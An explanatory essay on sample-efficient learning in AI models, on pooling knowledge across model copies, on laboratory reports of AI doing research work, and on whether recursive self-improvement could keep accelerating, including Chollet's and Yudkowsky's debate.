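Inherited knowledge speeds up learning in an environment like the one that shaped it, but slows learning in a very different one. Consider two learners estimating how often a coin lands heads. A blank learner starts at 50%, while a primed learner starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, so its first estimate is 73%. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, the primed learner is right before the first flip. But if the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, then after 100 flips with 7 heads the blank learner estimates 8% and the primed learner still estimates 40%.

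Evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, however. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. By the estimate given earlier, a model with 70 billion weights could memorise about 31 gigabytes. People therefore probably inherit a good starting structure and a good way of learning instead. This would explain why they need so little data, but developers would still have to find an equally good way for models to learn or make up for the lack of one with more data.

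After all that training, a model is most usefully compared with an adult who faces the same new task. With a harness that kept its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the median human player in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, so a trained model can learn very efficiently within its context. Models can't yet learn everything a job requires this efficiently, since the best system in the *Continual Learning Exam* passed fewer than half of the levels. They are also less efficient at learning by updating their weights, which usually takes hundreds of examples or many restatements of the same fact.

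### Pooling what many copies learn

A slow learner can still improve quickly if it gets enough experience each day. In his June 2025 essay, Patel argues that copies of a model able to learn on the job could do many different jobs at once and combine what they learned, which no human worker can do. He thinks such a system might soon become superintelligent even without better algorithms. Yudkowsky makes the related point that each person has to learn from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another.

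Suppose a thousand copies each work eight hours a day, and each learns a hundredth as much per hour as a person would. If nothing is lost when they pool what they learn, together they learn ten times as much per day as one person.

The copies would often learn the same things. If a problem comes up on one working day in a thousand, a person would meet it about once every four years. With a thousand copies, the chance that at least one meets it on the first day is 63%, and with two thousand it is only 86%. The extra copies would help mainly with rarer problems.

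Some lessons also take time, however many copies of a model are learning. If a company needs six months to find out whether a marketing plan worked, a thousand copies would have to wait six months too. Other lessons build on earlier ones, so a thousand copies with a day's experience each won't know what one copy would after a thousand days. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. He attributes their loss to slow communication between human brains. Copies of a model might communicate faster, but they would still have to learn some lessons in order.

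Combining changes to the weights is harder than combining notes. If a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, one copy could learn to multiply by 4 with weights of 1 and 4, and another with weights of 4 and 1. Averaging them gives weights of 2.5 and 2.5, so the merged network multiplies by 6.25. Developers avoid this in ordinary training by starting every copy from the same weights at each step and averaging the gradients before any weight changes. Copies that had worked separately for months would no longer have the same weights.

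A company can instead collect records from all the copies and train one model on them. Cursor already does this, but as Khurram Javed complained, one person's copy then can't learn anything specific to that person. Clients may want opposite things, such as fast or slow cuts in a video, and a law firm may forbid its copy from sharing anything in a client's files. A mistaken lesson would also spread to every copy at once.

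Notes are easier to share, because one copy of a model can read what another wrote. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) compares this sharing with writing, printing and digital networks, which let more people work in parallel and saved them from repeating one another's work. But shared notes have the same limits as one model's notes.

### What the laboratories report

Improvement between generations is already fast, and the companies now measure how much of the work their models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This covers work at the level Anthropic calls AL4, where people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their judgement would affect these figures.

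If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads, the rest took as long as before and no work ran in parallel, projects would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Under the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the pace. It may also help people with the rest, so the effect could be larger. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

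OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, so people can't leave the system alone for several days.

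Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect other figures from the companies:

| Measure | Reported change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines, not useful results |
| Productivity gain from Claude, in Anthropic's survey of its staff | About fourfold by April 2026 | Self-reported and probably too high |
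| How often Claude made the better research decision than a person | From 50% for 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 | Covers single decisions, not whole projects |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running coding models | A hundredfold in six months | Measures use, not benefit |

All four show models doing more of the work, but none measures how much sooner the next model arrives or how much better it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater AI participation in research doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained improvement.

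Outside evidence is scarce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit OpenAI's definition of an intern, under which people still choose the problems.

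### Is the loop strong enough to feed itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress in AI would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

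return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from algorithms > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product is 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips.

The first term is based on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that reaching a given level of ability takes a third of the computation. Staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has grown in proportion to effort, and the return is 1. The last term is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling efficiency raises that score by about 7 points.

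How much each extra point increases research output is unknown. If each point added about 15%, 7 points would roughly triple the research effort, enough to triple efficiency again without more people or chips. For that to hold, Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point above Opus 4.7, would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 is also 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is about 9% per point (1.09^16 is roughly 4). Seven points would then multiply research effort by only about 1.9. People would have to supply the rest, so on these figures the loop wouldn't sustain itself.

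Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and other estimates they list could reverse its conclusion. One is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point. The hundredfold rise in OpenAI's use of coding models also suggests that research inputs now grow faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold.

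An average over 16 points may also understate the recent gain per point. The researchers think this gain is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Doublings that get shorter or longer

A simple calculation shows why the strength of the loop matters so much. The figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose AI systems take 12 months to double in some measure of ability, and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

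12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

If each doubling instead takes 1.25 times as long, improvement never stops but keeps slowing down:

| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 | Time for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 40 months | 54 months | 59 months |
| The same | 60 months | 120 months | 240 months |
| 1.25 times | 98 months | 399 months | 343 years |

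This ratio depends on both how much harder each improvement gets and how much faster the system can work:

ratio = growth in the work needed / growth in the speed of doing it.

If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, it takes 0.8 times as long when research becomes 2.5 times as fast, and 1.25 times as long when research becomes 1.6 times as fast. AI helps with research in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first, so evidence that AI helps isn't enough to show whether progress will speed up. *From Grind to Grasp* cites a study of many industries, products and firms in which research effort rose while the progress from each unit of effort fell. Progress can accelerate even then, but only if the speed of research grows faster than the difficulty.

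No real system could follow the 0.8 pattern for long. The twentieth doubling would take about five days, while training a large model can take months. If training and testing took at least three months however fast the researchers were, progress would settle at four doublings a year from the eighth doubling on. That would still be very fast, but the total improvement after 60 months would be finite.

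However fast an AI system thinks, it still needs chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An AI system that produced ten times as many ideas would have the same chips to test them on, so it would also need to get better at choosing which ideas to test. Higher revenue could pay for more chips, but a company would also have to build data centres and find power for them.

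Progress can also come in spurts. If two stages of training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half, but any further saving has to come from the other stage. A program that runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double its speed on that chip. The easiest improvements to automate are often those a program can score, so early gains may come quickly and then run out.

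Checking changes also takes time. Fan and colleagues' self-editing model had to test each edit, and a test small enough to run quickly can miss a rare fault. If a company skips the checks, a harmful change could pass to the next generation and slow later improvements.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that feedback loops of this kind are common and don't explode. For example, better robots help make better robots, and richer investors have more to invest. He argued that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and opposing reactions limit such systems to roughly linear growth, or growth that levels off. His closest example was science, where he said physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous 50 years. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower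 fields.

Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few problems to learn from, and most human ability lies in books, tools and other people. He concluded that civilisation as a whole would create a superhuman AI, and that such an AI, like a single person, could not build a better one alone.

Yudkowsky replied that by the same argument, humans couldn't be much more capable than chimpanzees, who also depend on their surroundings. He added that the limits of individual people don't show what machines can do. No person could work out Go strategy alone and then beat the best players, but AlphaGo Zero did. He disputed the claim of linear growth by pointing to world economic output, which has grown exponentially even though any part of the economy could have become a bottleneck.

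He imagined researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that AI progress might become 50 times as fast, not a thousand. By that estimate, waiting for computers would cancel most of the gain, though a 50-fold speedup would still be enormous.

Yudkowsky is right that a bottleneck somewhere doesn't prove that progress will be slow, but his examples don't show that it will be explosive. Growth at a steady percentage means doublings of equal length, as in the middle row of the table. A single fiftyfold speed-up would shorten every doubling, but it wouldn't make each one shorter than the last. AlphaGo Zero also had exact rules and a definite winner at the end of each game, which AI research mostly lacks.

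Chollet's argument doesn't prove impossibility, since he gives no reason why a ratio below 1 couldn't last for several doublings. It is stronger as a reason to expect limits. The two disagree about the size of numbers that neither had in 2017 and that researchers can still estimate only roughly.

### What lasting memory would change

Memory could speed up research once without making it keep accelerating. Suppose a research agent stops rereading the same code and repeating the same failed experiments, and this cuts a quarter off the time for every doubling. With a ratio of 0.8, meaning each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, all the doublings would fit into 45 months instead of 60. With a ratio of 1.25, progress would start faster but still slow down as before.

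The ratio would change only if what the system learns in each round saved more work in the next. An agent might learn from hundreds of experiments which results on small models also hold for large ones, and then need fewer tests to find the next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* calls it a "recursive gain" when a successor needs less work to achieve a similar advance than the system that helped build it, and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for such gains that continue through a series of systems. This is close to Lampinen's cumulative learning, applied to AI research.

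The benefit of lasting memory in models may be smaller than it sounds, because AI companies already keep code, experimental records and experienced staff between generations of models. Lasting memory would help most where useful knowledge is only in people's heads, such as a sense of which ideas are worth trying. It wouldn't shorten a training run, and someone would have to check the lessons the models kept.

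Memory could matter more for how widely the gains spread. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code that a program can score, from the broad abilities that most jobs need. AI research could accelerate on narrow abilities while models improved slowly at video editing for lack of data. They suggest that a narrow system might change this by discovering a highly sample-efficient algorithm that lets models update their weights while in use. A video editor's model could then learn from the editor's own clients, without waiting for a company to collect the data and train a successor.
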